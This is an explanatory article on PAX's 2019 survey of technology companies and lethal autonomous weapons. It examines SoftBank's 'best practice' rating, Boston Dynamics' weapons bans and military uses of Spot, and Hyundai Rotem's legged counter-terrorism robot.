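# SoftBank's "best practice" rating in PAX's 2019 survey on lethal autonomous weapons

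## How PAX rated fifty technology companies in 2019

In August 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX published *Don't be evil?*, a survey that graded fifty technology companies on the risk that their work would end up in lethal autonomous weapons. Seven companies earned the top grade, "best practice". One of them was SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms and investment group that then owned Boston Dynamics, an American maker of walking robots.

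PAX co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks an international treaty against fully autonomous weapons and had 129 member organisations in 60 countries by November 2019. The survey was one of four PAX reports, which covered states, technology companies, arms makers and universities. PAX hoped the series would supply facts for the treaty debate and get companies to put in writing what they would not do.

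In *Slippery Slope* (2019), the series' report on arms makers, Slijper defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. Control is meaningful only if a person, not a machine, really makes the decision to use force. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so it could fit a drone, tank, fighter jet or ship. It excludes a good deal of military technology, including a robot with a gun if a person really decides when it fires. PAX does not necessarily object to armed forces using artificial intelligence (AI) for take-off and landing, navigation or refuelling.

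Technology companies were relevant to the survey because much of what they make is dual-use, meaning it is made for civilian purposes but can also serve military ones. *Don't Be Evil*, a Clingendael Spectator article about the survey, gives the example of Microsoft's HoloLens, augmented-reality goggles designed for technicians, doctors and gamers. In November 2018, news emerged of a $480 million contract to supply the US military with 100,000 of the headsets for training and combat. That year, Google employees also protested against their company's involvement in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video images, and Google let the contract lapse.

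### The companies and the questions

PAX chose fifty companies with headquarters in twelve countries. Each worked in at least one of six fields: big tech, hardware, AI software and system integration, pattern recognition, autonomous and swarming aircraft, and ground robots. *New Report* (Gronlund, 2019), written for the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, lists all fifty, including twenty American companies, nine Chinese, six Israeli and one Japanese, SoftBank. The list includes well-known companies such as Amazon and Samsung, and little-known ones such as Corenova Technologies, which develops drone swarms. Because PAX chose companies for their relevance rather than by sampling, the share that did well or badly cannot be generalised to the whole technology sector.

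PAX sent each company a short questionnaire about its current activities and its policies on lethal autonomous weapons, but only some replied. PAX also did its own research, which Klare (2019), in *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*, described as a reading of open sources.

### From three criteria to three grades

PAX then put three questions to the material on each company, which PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, its summary of the findings, lists as follows:

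1. Is the company developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons?
2. Does it work on relevant military projects?
3. Has it committed itself not to contribute to the development of such weapons?

PAX rated a company "high concern" if it met the first two descriptions and had made no commitment. This group had 21 companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Intel and Palantir. PAX rated seven companies "best practice" and the remaining 22 "medium concern".

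According to Gronlund, PAX put a company in the medium group if it did military work with relevant technology but told PAX it was not working on autonomous weapons, or if it had no known military work and did not answer the questionnaire. (Klare puts companies that did military work and did not answer in both the medium and high groups, which would make the two overlap; only Gronlund's version fits the grades.) Not answering therefore hurt a company's rating much more if PAX could find military business.

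PAX's top grade, "best practice", has been described in two ways that set slightly different standards. In its summary, PAX reserved the grade for a company that had "clearly committed" to keeping its technology out of the development and production of lethal autonomous weapons. Klare described the best-practice companies as those that had explained their policies for preventing such use. In PAX's later report on the arms industry, Slijper similarly defined best practice as a company "explaining in response to our survey how human control is ensured". To explain its policy, a company has to say something about how it will keep its word, whereas it might easily make a one-sentence commitment without having any procedure behind it.

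### How the rule worked on particular companies

IBM and Oracle had both bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's ten-billion-dollar cloud computing contract, and failed to qualify, but PAX rated Oracle as high concern and IBM as medium. The difference that shows in Gronlund's company profiles is that IBM answered the survey, confirming that it was not currently developing lethal autonomous weapons, while Oracle's entry has no answer. IBM's long record of military work, which included supercomputers for nuclear weapons research, did not put it in the high-concern group.

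IBM's denial did not earn it the highest rating either. IBM had described what it was doing at the time but had made no promise about the future. Siemens, the German industrial group, was rated the same way. It told PAX that it was "not active in this business area" and that it carried out heightened checks wherever its components, technology or financing might go to a military purpose. Some of the best-practice companies could show less of a procedure than that. But Siemens had research links with the US military, and it had promised to scrutinise military deals, not to refuse them.

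The rating of Percepto, an Israeli maker of patrol drones for industrial sites, is harder to explain. Gronlund lists no relevant military project for it, and it told PAX that lethal weapons were "completely out of the scope of our work". Neither criterion for medium concern seems to fit the company, yet it received that rating. The likeliest explanation is that PAX took the reply as a description of Percepto's market rather than a commitment. If so, the difference between the top two grades could depend on whether a company's reply covered its future intentions. SoftBank also had no relevant military project listed, but its answer disclaimed any future intention as well, and it was rated best practice.

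General Robotics, an Israeli company, sells a robot called Dogo to counter-terrorist units. Ghermezian (2016), in *Israeli High-Tech Company Unveils Portable Killer Combat Robot (VIDEO)*, reported that it carries a standard Glock 26 pistol and can be fitted with pepper spray instead. An operator controls it remotely. The company's chief executive told PAX that its position was not to allow lethal autonomous weapons without human supervision and a "human final active decision". PAX rated General Robotics best practice. The rating follows directly from the definition, which depends on who decides to fire and not on whether the robot is armed. Roboteam, another Israeli maker of military ground robots, was rated high concern, and Gronlund records no answer from the company.

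### The seven best-practice companies

The table sets out the seven, with the substance of the answers that PAX and Gronlund reported.

| Company | Country | Field | What it told PAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Dynamics | UK | Autonomous drones | Its charter and its tie to Oxford University rule out weaponising its products |
| Arbe Robotics | Israel | Autonomous vehicles | It will sign agreements in which customers confirm that they make no military use of its technology |
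| General Robotics | Israel | Ground robots | A human must take the final decision |
| Google | US | AI, search, recognition software | Its AI Principles exclude weapons, and a formal review covers new projects and deals |
| Hivemapper | US | Mapping from video | It wants humans in control of all lethal decisions |
| SoftBank | Japan | Telecoms, robotics | It has no weapons business and no intention to develop military technology |
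| VisionLabs | Russia | Visual recognition | Its contracts prohibit military use, and it monitors what partners build |

These commitments differ greatly in kind. VisionLabs claimed to have a legal instrument and a way of following it up. Google had a published rule and a review body, which by its own count had carried out more than a hundred reviews. Arbe said it would sign agreements. Hivemapper's founder, as quoted by Gronlund, expressed a wish about the world that does not bind the company, although he had also signed an open letter on the subject in 2015.

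Some of the seven companies rated "best practice" had military connections. The British defence ministry's research laboratory had helped to pay for Skeeter, a drone by Animal Dynamics. Hivemapper's software could help an air force to model bombing. Gronlund lists no military projects for SoftBank in her table, but she notes in her profile of the company that in 2017 it took over two robot makers, Boston Dynamics and Schaft, both with connections to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

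PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*, a companion piece to the survey, advised companies to commit themselves publicly and adopt a clear policy. To carry out the policy, an ethics committee should assess every project, and the company should examine the possible uses of all the technology it develops. Its contracts should prohibit using the technology in lethal autonomous weapons. Employees should know what they are working on and be free to discuss their concerns.

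The grade looks lenient compared with this list. Google's review procedure and VisionLabs' contract clause correspond to items on it, and Arbe's planned agreements come close. The published answers of General Robotics, Hivemapper and SoftBank mention no ethics committee or contract clause. PAX evidently treated these measures as advice rather than as a condition of the top grade. That is defensible in a first survey meant to get companies to take a position at all, but it means that "best practice" included companies that had only made a promise as well as those with some procedure for keeping it.

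### What the grade could not show

PAX based the ranking on companies' public statements, policies and publicly known military contracts, together with their survey answers. PAX did not audit compliance, and desk research like this cannot establish whether companies did what they said. For example, VisionLabs wrote that it monitored its partners' products, and PAX reported this without inspecting a contract or a product. Similarly, PAX quoted Google's answer about its hundred reviews, which left out how many projects the reviewers turned down.

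The evidence is stronger for the low grades than for the high ones. It was on record that Microsoft was bidding for JEDI and had not told PAX what work it would refuse, though readers may disagree about what such a bid implies. A best-practice grade rested mainly on what a company said about itself, usually in a few sentences from someone with an interest in sounding responsible.

The rating also dates from 2019, and companies can change their policies. Google, the best known of the seven, has done so. Its 2018 AI Principles excluded "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. In February 2025 Google replaced them with principles that have no list of excluded applications, and so dropped the weapons clause. In a post on Google's blog presenting the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika,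 a senior vice-president, argued that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI with aims that include supporting national security. The new principles still refer to human oversight and international law, and dropping the clause does not show that Google has built an autonomous weapon. But the clause was the core of the commitment PAX had praised, and Google could remove it by editing its own policy.

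PAX appears never to have graded the fifty technology companies again. In its next round of grading, in November 2019, Slijper applied the same three labels to fifty arms producers, but changed the second criterion to whether the company worked on increasingly autonomous weapons. He rated four as best practice, 16 as medium concern and 30 as high concern. PAX's *Conflicted Intelligence* then dealt with universities. PAX returned to the technology industry in 2026 in a joint report, Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*. One of its key findings is that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines", but this is a judgement on the industry and does not give companies new grades. PAX's *Killer Robots* page, which presents its research on the subject, still offers *Don't be evil?* as its study of the technology sector.

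## What SoftBank promised, and what it did while it owned Boston Dynamics

The published part of SoftBank's reply is only a few sentences long. PAX gave some of it as quotation and some as summary, and the commitment on lethal autonomous weapons appears only in the summary. In PAX's *Google and IBM aren’t building lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a press release on the survey, SoftBank is said to have stated that it will not develop such weapons. The words that PAX then quoted from SoftBank itself make three other points:

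- The philosophy "at SoftBank Corp." is to use the "Information Revolution" for the well-being of people and society.
- The company does "not have a weapons business".
- It has "no intention to develop technologies that could be used for military purposes".

None of these mentions autonomous weapons. SoftBank may have mentioned them in a part of the reply that PAX did not quote, or PAX may have inferred the commitment from the last point. That inference would be fair, since a company that does not intend to develop any military technology does not intend to develop autonomous weapons. But the commitment would then be no stronger than the statement PAX inferred it from.

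The statement of philosophy rules nothing out, and an arms maker could say the same. The denial of a weapons business is more definite, but it describes only the company as it was in 2019. PAX rated IBM "medium concern" despite a similar denial. A company with no weapons business can also still sell an army computers, vehicles or robots. The case for SoftBank's rating therefore depends mostly on its statement of intention.

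That statement is much broader than anything PAX had asked for. Military purposes include transport, navigation and reconnaissance as well as weapons. The words "could be used" widen it further, because they cover whatever a technology is capable of, regardless of what its maker intends. They come close to a definition of dual-use technology. An army could use a mobile phone network, or any robot that climbs stairs with a camera on its back. Taken literally, the statement was untrue when SoftBank wrote it, because SoftBank owned Boston Dynamics. SoftBank probably meant that it did not intend to develop technology *for* military purposes, which would leave it free to build a robot for construction sites even if an army might one day buy one.

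The statement is also weak because it reports only an intention, which a company can change without breaking its word. SoftBank didn't say how long the intention would hold, who would review it or what would happen if the company departed from it. It mentioned only developing military technology, not selling, leasing or investing in it. The statement put no obligation on anyone outside SoftBank, whereas VisionLabs can enforce its contractual ban on military use against its customers. Of the measures that PAX recommended, the statement met only the first, which was to make a commitment.

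### Which SoftBank gave the answer

"SoftBank" could mean either of two companies. SoftBank Group Corp. is the investment holding company at the head of the group, and SoftBank Corp. is its separately listed telecoms subsidiary in Japan. They are easy to confuse, partly because the holding company was called SoftBank Corp. until 2015. PAX credited the answer to "Boston Dynamics owner Softbank", but the company named in the quotation is SoftBank Corp.

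The announcements of the two sales point to the holding company as the owner. In June 2017 SoftBank Group Corp. announced that "a subsidiary", which it did not name, had agreed to buy Boston Dynamics from Alphabet, Google's parent company. TechCentral reported at the time that it was unclear whether Boston Dynamics would stay within SoftBank or join the Vision Fund, the group's $93 billion technology fund. When the group agreed to sell control to Hyundai, SoftBank (2020) again named SoftBank Group Corp. as the party to the deal, and said that it would keep about 20% "through one of its affiliates", also unnamed. The telecoms company is also a subsidiary of the group, so the announcements do not rule it out as the owner, but neither mentions it or suggests that it ever held the shares.

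If SoftBank Corp. was answering only for itself, its promise did not cover Boston Dynamics, and PAX based its top grade for robotics on a telephone company's statement. But whoever drafted the reply may have used the old name loosely and meant the whole group. The reply's reference to the "Information Revolution" is weak evidence for this second reading. Masayoshi Son, the group's founder, used the phrase when he announced the purchase of Boston Dynamics, and it is still part of the group's corporate philosophy, but a subsidiary may well borrow its parent's slogan.

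Even a promise by the whole group would not have bound its subsidiaries, which are separate companies, unless the parent turned it into an instruction. SoftBank Group Corp. had the power to give such an instruction to a company it controlled. In SoftBank's *Management Policy and Priority Issues to Address* (2026), the group describes itself as exercising "overall control" over its subsidiaries, associates and investees as an investment portfolio, with the aim of raising the value of its holdings. That description was published seven years after PAX's survey. No published instruction from SoftBank to Boston Dynamics about military customers has come to light.

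The answer covers the group's investments even less well. Gronlund says SoftBank had invested in the chip maker NVIDIA through the Vision Fund and held about 30% of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. PAX graded Alibaba separately, as a medium concern, so it evidently did not think SoftBank's answer covered every company in which SoftBank had a large stake. The quoted answer does not mention customers.

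PAX did not grade Boston Dynamics separately, however. The company was the best-known reason to ask SoftBank about robots, and SoftBank received a good rating while it owned the company. It is therefore reasonable to compare SoftBank's promise with what Boston Dynamics did, although SoftBank Corp. may never have meant to speak for Boston Dynamics.

### From military research to commercial robots

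Boston Dynamics began in 1992 as an offshoot of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and relied for years on American defence funding. DARPA paid for BigDog, a four-legged robot from 2005 meant to carry loads for soldiers over ground too rough for vehicles. The project ended after the robot's engine proved too loud for combat. According to Fortune (2022), Boston Dynamics won a further DARPA contract worth nearly $10 million in 2012. Tobe (2017), in *Finally! Google sells Boston Dynamics to SoftBank*, still described it as a company that had designed two- and four-legged robots for the military.

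Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013, and the defence work wound down. SoftBank bought it in 2017 on undisclosed terms. In the announcement, Son spoke of making life "easier, safer and more fulfilling" and Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, spoke of "useful applications", but neither mentioned defence. Fortune, citing CNBC, credits Google, SoftBank and Hyundai in turn with pushing the company towards commercial robots.

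When SoftBank bought Boston Dynamics, the company had a military past but was moving away from military work. That fits the narrower reading of the answer SoftBank gave PAX two years later. The answer became harder to stand by once Boston Dynamics had a product that anyone could order, because customers would then have a say in how the robots were used.

### Spot's sales terms

That product was Spot, a four-legged robot weighing about 30 kilograms. Raibert discussed it with the news agency AFP in November 2019, three months after the survey came out. Bonnard (2019), in *Robots 'not evil' says Boston Dynamics as humanoids go viral*, reported him as claiming that the robots "won't be turned into weapons". This paraphrase is stronger than Raibert's quoted remarks. He said that the licence did not allow customers to harm or intimidate a person with the robot, and added, "We don't want anybody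 to weaponise them." Boston Dynamics then planned to ship a thousand robots by the following summer, and it could forbid customers to weaponise them but could not guarantee that they would comply.

The sales terms put the prohibition into a contract. Tyson (2021), in *Boston Dynamics Spot seen in combat testing scenarios*, quoted the version in force in April 2021. It barred customers from using Spot as a weapon, from harming or intimidating people or animals with it, and from using it "to enable any weapon". The last phrase would cover a robot that carries a gun, and arguably one that finds targets for a gun mounted on something else.

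The terms were stricter in one respect than the contract clause PAX recommended, because they ruled out weapons of every kind, including those that a person aims and fires. But they were far narrower than the clause VisionLabs described, and narrower than SoftBank's own statement, because they did not exclude armed forces. A soldier could send Spot round a corner to look for an enemy without breaking them. SoftBank had told PAX that it had no intention of developing technology with possible military uses, but in the spring of 2021 its subsidiary was selling a robot on terms that an army could accept.

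The prohibition's value depended on what Boston Dynamics could do about a breach. Under the December 2025 version of its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, a customer who intentionally uses the robot as a weapon automatically loses the software licence, and the company may disable some or all of the robot's functions. This is a serious remedy because the robot cannot walk without its software. The ban has the same wording as in 2021, but the remedy may have been different then. Boston Dynamics wrote the terms, so they count in SoftBank's favour only to the extent that SoftBank asked for them or would have insisted on them, and there is no evidence of either.

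### Police customers

Raibert also told Bonnard that the company was doing "a little bit of work" in public safety, such as police sending a robot instead of an officer to a site with hazardous materials, a bomb threat or an unknown package. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia and so a weak source, in November 2019 the Massachusetts State Police became the first police force to use Spot, including in its bomb squad.

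This does not conflict with anything SoftBank told PAX, because police work is not military work and a robot that inspects a suspicious package is not a weapon. But army engineers could use the same robot for the same job, so the word "military" does little to distinguish one use of a general-purpose robot from another. The worry with police use is surveillance and intimidation. Spot's licence already forbade intimidation in 2019, and the 2025 version also required American police customers to publish a policy for using the robot, which should address weaponisation among other things.

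Boston Dynamics was sensitive about Spot's image. In February 2021 it publicly objected to an art project involving the robot, saying the project "fundamentally misrepresents Spot", according to a Gizmodo article about people who fit weapons to commercial robots. A few weeks later it had to respond to a case involving an army.

### The French army trial

On 30 and 31 March 2021, cadets at the French military academy of Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan practised combat with the help of several robots, including a Spot. The dates come from the academy's Twitter post, reproduced in *Boston Dynamics robot used in French military training* (2021). The academy named its combined-arms school and its research centre as the organisers, and described the theme as the "robotisation" of the battlefield.

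Overt Defense's *French Army Tests Robots in Combat Scenarios* (2021) describes the four robots tested. Spot did reconnaissance. Barakuda, a wheeled robot from the French company Shark Robotics, carried a shield for soldiers to advance behind, and Ultro, another ground vehicle, served as a pack robot. The fourth, the Optio X-20 from the Estonian company Milrem Robotics, is a remote-controlled tracked vehicle armed with an automatic cannon. The tests were meant to make the students think about robots in both attack and defence.

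Freethink's *Robot dog helps military students “survive” combat training* reports that the cadets ran each exercise once with a robot and once without. They found that the robots slowed them down, and Spot's battery died during one exercise. One student nevertheless said that he had "died" in the urban combat phase without robots and survived when a robot scouted ahead. Freethink saw no weapon on Spot in the photographs. In this training exercise, the army was still testing whether a walking camera, an idea borrowed from the building trade, was useful.

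Shark Robotics, also a European distributor for Boston Dynamics, had supplied the Spot. Accounts differ on how much Boston Dynamics knew. Michael Perry, its vice-president of business development, told The Verge, "We're learning about it as you are." HotHardware's *Watch Boston Dynamics Spot Robot Dog As Man's Best Friend* took this to mean that the company did not know about the sale to the army. Freethink, drawing on the same interview, reported that the company knew Shark Robotics had sold a Spot to Saint-Cyr. A correction of 9 April to Tangermann's *Boston Dynamics Robot Runs Out of Battery During Military Combat Drill* reconciles most of this by stating that Boston Dynamics knew the French military was testing Spot but did not know about this particular exercise.

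Tangermann reports Perry's view that military use is valid where it keeps people out of harm's way, and Perry did not treat the trial as an abuse of the robot. Boston Dynamics therefore knew that an army was using its robot, and it defended this kind of use in principle.

Critics can fairly call this a breach of SoftBank's broad statement. Scouting for infantry is a military purpose in any ordinary sense, and the technology used for it was developed by a company SoftBank owned. SoftBank cannot argue that the use was unforeseeable, because its own wording was "could be used" and Boston Dynamics had spent years building walking robots for soldiers. SoftBank had agreed in December 2020 to sell control of the company to Hyundai, but the sale had not yet closed.

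In SoftBank's defence, it said it did not intend to develop military technology, and a customer's choice does not show what the developer intended. Boston Dynamics had sold hundreds of Spots by the end of 2020, to industries such as power, construction and mining, and one reaching a military school through a distributor does not make Spot a military project. The defence is even stronger on lethal autonomous weapons, because an unarmed Spot cannot attack anyone and so falls outside PAX's definition, whoever is using it. Even the Optio would fall outside the definition as long as its remote operator decided when to fire. The ban on enabling a weapon could have applied only if Spot had been finding targets for the Optio's cannon, and none of the reports describes that.

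The trial therefore did not breach the commitment that earned SoftBank its grade. It does cast doubt on the broad statement, mainly because of Perry's reply rather than the use of one Spot at Saint-Cyr. If the statement had been a working policy at Boston Dynamics, Perry, its vice-president, would have had to explain why a military customer had the robot at all. Instead he explained which military uses were acceptable. There is no sign that SoftBank corrected him before it completed the sale of its controlling stake to Hyundai on 21 June 2021 (SoftBank, 2021).

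## What became of the promise when Hyundai bought Boston Dynamics

In December 2020, SoftBank agreed to sell 80% of Boston Dynamics to Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, for about $880 million, according to The Robot Report. The price valued the company at about $1.1 billion, and a SoftBank affiliate kept the other 20%. After the sale closed in June 2021, SoftBank no longer controlled Boston Dynamics. Anything SoftBank had promised PAX could then apply to the robots only if Hyundai adopted the promise or Boston Dynamics had its own rules.

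No publicly known term of the sale committed Hyundai to any limit on weapons. Published accounts of the deal cover the price, the division of the shares and each side's rights over SoftBank's remaining stake. These accounts only summarise the contract, so it could contain a private clause on weapons. But neither company appears to have mentioned one, and outsiders could not hold Hyundai to a clause they had never seen. If SoftBank's answer to PAX came only from its Japanese telecoms company, SoftBank may not have thought there was any promise to pass on.

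### SoftBank's last shares

By 2026 SoftBank's stake in Boston Dynamics had fallen from 20% to 9.65%. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect*, reports that the company had raised new capital several times since 2021, and that Chung Euisun, Hyundai's executive chair, had contributed his own money. When a company issues new shares, any owner who does not buy a proportionate part of them ends up with a smaller percentage. If SoftBank neither bought nor sold shares in those five years, the total number of shares slightly more than doubled. Just before the final sale, Chung held 22.6%, and two group companies, HMG Global and Hyundai Glovis, held 56.4% and 11.25%.

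The original deal gave SoftBank a put option, the right to make Hyundai buy its shares, and gave Hyundai a matching right to buy them. According to *日 소뱅 보유 보스턴다이내믹스 9% 잔여지분 향방 주목* (양, 2026), these rights applied if Boston Dynamics did not list on a stock exchange within a set period, and it did not. On 19 June 2026, Reuters cited a Korean newspaper's report that SoftBank wanted to use its option, in *Hyundai to buy SoftBank's remaining stake in Boston Dynamics for $325 million*.

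Hyundai confirmed the purchase on 16 July but did not disclose the price. Yang and Kim cite local estimates of about 500 billion won, or $335 million, in *Hyundai Motor Group to own Boston Dynamics in full*. Lee reports that Chung would pay about $80 million for a quarter of the shares on sale, which implies a total of roughly $320 million. The $325 million figure is therefore plausible, though it comes from the press, not either company. That price would value Boston Dynamics at about $3.4 billion, three times as much as in 2020.

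The last shares changed hands between 16 July and 30 September 2026. In its third-quarter filing, which *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Byun, 2026) reported on 17 November, Hyundai Glovis said that the parties had exercised the remaining options during the quarter and that its own stake had risen to 12.47% by the end of September. Chung and the group's companies now own all of Boston Dynamics.

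Nothing suggests that weapons played a part in SoftBank's exit. The option depended on a stock market listing, and 양 links the expected sale to SoftBank's wish to concentrate its money on OpenAI. As a minority shareholder, SoftBank could have objected to military customers between 2021 and 2026, but there is no public record that it did. Its departure in 2026 changed little for the robots because it had given up control five years earlier.

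### The rules Boston Dynamics set for itself

Boston Dynamics' own rules took the place of whatever SoftBank had promised. The ban on weapons in Spot's sales terms predated the sale to Hyundai and stayed in place afterwards. By October 2022 at the latest, the company had also published ethical principles, in which it promises not to authorise or work with anyone who wants to "use our robots as weapons or autonomous targeting systems". It says it will take unspecified "appropriate measures" if someone uses its products for harm.

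The mention of targeting matters to PAX's question because an unarmed robot that picks out people for a gun mounted elsewhere could be part of a lethal autonomous weapon. Spot's sales terms at most arguably cover this case, while the principles cover it explicitly. The principles are less clear about reconnaissance. A robot that shows soldiers where an enemy is hiding also gives them what they need to shoot him, and the principles do not define where reconnaissance ends and targeting begins.

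The principles do not exclude armed forces. Boston Dynamics writes that it is willing to serve American federal, state and local governments "and their allies" in keeping people safe, as long as they follow its terms of use.

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers signed an open letter to their industry. The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. The letter, which appears in full in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, contains these undertakings:

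- The signatories will not weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and will not support others in doing so.
- They will review what customers intend to do with the robots "when possible".
- They will explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

The immediate cause was a series of private attempts to fit weapons to robots on general sale. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios he was worried about "makeshift efforts by individuals" and asked for policy to stop them. Armies were a lesser concern, and the signatories said they had no objection to the "existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and enforce the law.

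The rest of the letter does not support reading that exception as permission to arm robots for a government. The promise not to weaponise contains no exemption for state customers, and a new robot fitted with a gun is not an existing technology. More likely, the signatories did not want to seem opposed to military drones or armed police. The exception still put them far from PAX's campaign for a treaty.

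The words "when possible" are a more serious weakness. A maker can question a customer who orders directly, but it may know much less about one who buys through a distributor or second-hand, as the French army's trial showed in 2021. The letter also sets up no outside check and no penalty for a signatory that breaks its word. Boston Dynamics' *An ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities* adds that the company works closely with prospective customers to understand their plans and stays in contact with them after the sale. That goes further than the letter, but the company gives no figures for orders it has refused or robots it has disabled.

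These rules are stricter about weapons than SoftBank's answer to PAX, but they allow more military work. SoftBank's commitment on weapons covered only lethal autonomous ones. The letter covers any weapon on a general-purpose robot, including one that a person aims and fires by remote control. It also rules out helping others to arm such robots, whereas SoftBank had spoken only of what it would develop itself. But SoftBank had said it did not intend to develop technology with possible military uses, and Boston Dynamics does not try to avoid such uses. In its post on the letter, Boston Dynamics commits to "partnering with" military and other agencies that protect the public. It lists inspecting unexploded ordnance among Spot's existing uses and recommends mobile robots for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

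The newer rules are a better safeguard against armed robots because they describe a specific act that an outsider could recognise, and the sales terms attach a contractual consequence to it. But anyone who had valued SoftBank's broader statement because it seemed to keep the company away from armies lost that assurance.

### The campaign's objections

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter but pointed out its limits. In the campaign's *Robotics industry takes a stand*, Catherine Connolly noted that the pledge covered only one class of robot and did not rule out work with armed forces or police on other kinds. She also quoted James Vincent's observation in The Verge that the robots could still do surveillance and reconnaissance alongside army units.

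Connolly then turned to Hyundai Rotem, a maker of tanks and trains in the same group as Boston Dynamics. Citing a press release, she claimed that the company was developing a legged robot for counter-terrorism that combined "unmanned weapon systems" with autonomous technology, and that another of its military robots, with both legs and wheels, was "based on Spot". The first claim holds up well, but the second appears to be a mistake.

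The wording Connolly quotes about weapon systems also appears in *Hyundai Rotem to Develop Multi-Legged Walking Defense Robot*, a Defense Post article that cites the Korean news outlet Aju Business Daily. The remark about Spot appears in Aju's own coverage, but it describes a different robot. Reporting on a defence exhibition in October 2021, Aju Business Daily (2021) described Hyundai Rotem's robot DOSS, which drives on wheels over flat ground and walks over rough ground. In the next paragraph, it said that the parent group had revealed a robot called TIGER "based on Spot". Aju repeated the two descriptions side by side in April 2022, and a reader could easily think they were about the same robot.

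The claim is doubtful even for TIGER. Hyundai Motor Group (2021) presented TIGER that February, before it controlled Boston Dynamics, and named its own New Horizons Studio as the developer, with the American companies Autodesk and Sundberg-Ferar as partners. TIGER was also a concept for carrying loads over difficult terrain, not a weapon.

Hyundai Rotem's announcement of DOSS credits "Hyundai Motor Group's intelligent robot technology" and does not mention Spot, according to Woo (2021), in *Hyundai Rotem Presents Hydrogen and Unmanned-Based Future Weapon System Roadmap at ADEX*. The group included Boston Dynamics by then, so the phrase could include its work, but Hyundai Rotem is not known to have said that DOSS derives from Spot. Hyundai Rotem listed DOSS's missions as reconnaissance, guarding a perimeter, and moving supplies and casualties. At the same exhibition, it showed a separate unmanned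 vehicle carrying an anti-tank missile.

### Hyundai Rotem's legged robot

The counter-terrorism robot is much better documented. Hyundai Rotem announced in August 2022 that it would build the robot for the South Korean army by 2024, under a fast-track programme of the state arms procurement agency. Kim's *Four-legged robot for counter-terrorism operations to be introduced* lists the equipment users could attach, including a robot arm, a remote weapon control device, stun grenades and a tear gas dispenser. Hyundai Rotem expected soldiers to send the robot ahead of them in cities to find the enemy, and to use it for reconnaissance with infantry. Connolly was right that a company in the same group was developing a legged robot that could carry weapons.

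However, Hyundai Rotem was adapting a civilian robot from Rainbow Robotics, another South Korean company, not one from Boston Dynamics, and would do the system integration itself. Park's *Hyundai Rotem begins development of 'multi-legged walking robot' for counter-terrorism operations* also reports this. Lee Jung-ho, Rainbow's chief executive, had told Aju that its robot used "100 percent of our own technology, know-how, and parts". He had a commercial interest in saying so, but his statement agrees with Hyundai Rotem's account. The robot also falls outside PAX's definition as long as an operator controls its weapon.

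The army received the robot on schedule. A Hyundai Rotem official told Majumdar (*KADEX 2024*, 2024) that the company had delivered four in August 2024 for tests until the end of that year, and that the robot was meant to support surveillance and combat missions. The procurement agency emphasized safety more, describing a robot that checks buildings for threats before troops go in (The Korea Times, *Arms agency test-deploys multi-legged counter-terrorism robot*, 2024).

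Hyundai Rotem has since expanded the work, winning two state research projects in May 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Hyundai Rotem Wins Consecutive National Physical AI Projects*. One is for software that lets an operator direct several kinds of robot at once in ordinary language, which the company plans to use with its legged robot. The other, for the state's defence research agency, includes a new four-legged robot that has detachable wheels and can make decisions on the spot when it loses contact with its central server. Its named equipment is a robot arm and explosive detectors, not weapons. But PAX's question about human control would become pressing if anyone armed a robot that can act while cut off from its operators.

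An army order may follow, as the procurement agency began planning a purchase of robot dogs in July 2026, with an open tender expected in early 2027. 이데일리 expects Hyundai Rotem to compete mainly with Hanwha Aerospace (*軍 '로봇개' 사업 본격화…현대로템·한화에어로, 또 무인체계 수주전*, 2026). In November, 함 reported that Hyundai Rotem would invest 1.8 trillion won, well over $1 billion, by 2028 as it expanded its robotics and AI business and moved further into unmanned systems (*전차 만들던 회사가 로봇까지”... 현대로템, 3년간 1.8조 투자해 미래사업 키운다*, 2026).

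None of this breaks the 2022 letter, because Boston Dynamics signed only for itself and neither Hyundai Motor Group nor Hyundai Rotem signed. The letter would still forbid Boston Dynamics to help its sister company arm a general-purpose robot, because it covers software and support for others. There is no evidence that it has done so. Full ownership may make such help easier to arrange. Byun reports that industry insiders expect faster cooperation between the group's companies, although the plans described there concern car factories. Neither Hyundai nor Boston Dynamics appears to have answered the campaign publicly.

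### Boston Dynamics' own record

Boston Dynamics appears to have kept its pledge. There is no documented case since June 2021 of the company arming a robot or knowingly supplying one to a customer who meant to arm it. But the absence of reports is limited evidence, because the company would have little reason to publicise a customer's breach and outsiders cannot see how it reviews orders.

Playter, who had spoken for the letter in 2022, resigned in 2026. Rohit Prasad, previously Amazon's head scientist for AI, took over as chief executive on 7 October. The letter carries the company's name, so Playter's departure did not cancel it. Prasad does not seem to have made any public statement about weapons, but two months in the post is too short a time to judge him. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) describes industrial plans. Boston Dynamics aims to build 30,000 humanoid robots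 by 2028, and 25,000 of them are to work in Hyundai's and Kia's own factories. If it keeps to that plan, most of the new robots will stay inside the Hyundai group, so misuse by an outside buyer is less of a danger than with Spot.

The US Army has begun to look for military uses for humanoids. Its xTechHumanoid competition drew 103 submissions, from which it chose ten finalists and then, in September 2026, five winners. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) lists the winners as ACES Group, IHMC Robotics, Hydroplane Limited, Ras Labs and Velocity Explorations. Boston Dynamics is not among them, and there is no public sign that it entered, but it could have made one of the 98 unsuccessful submissions.

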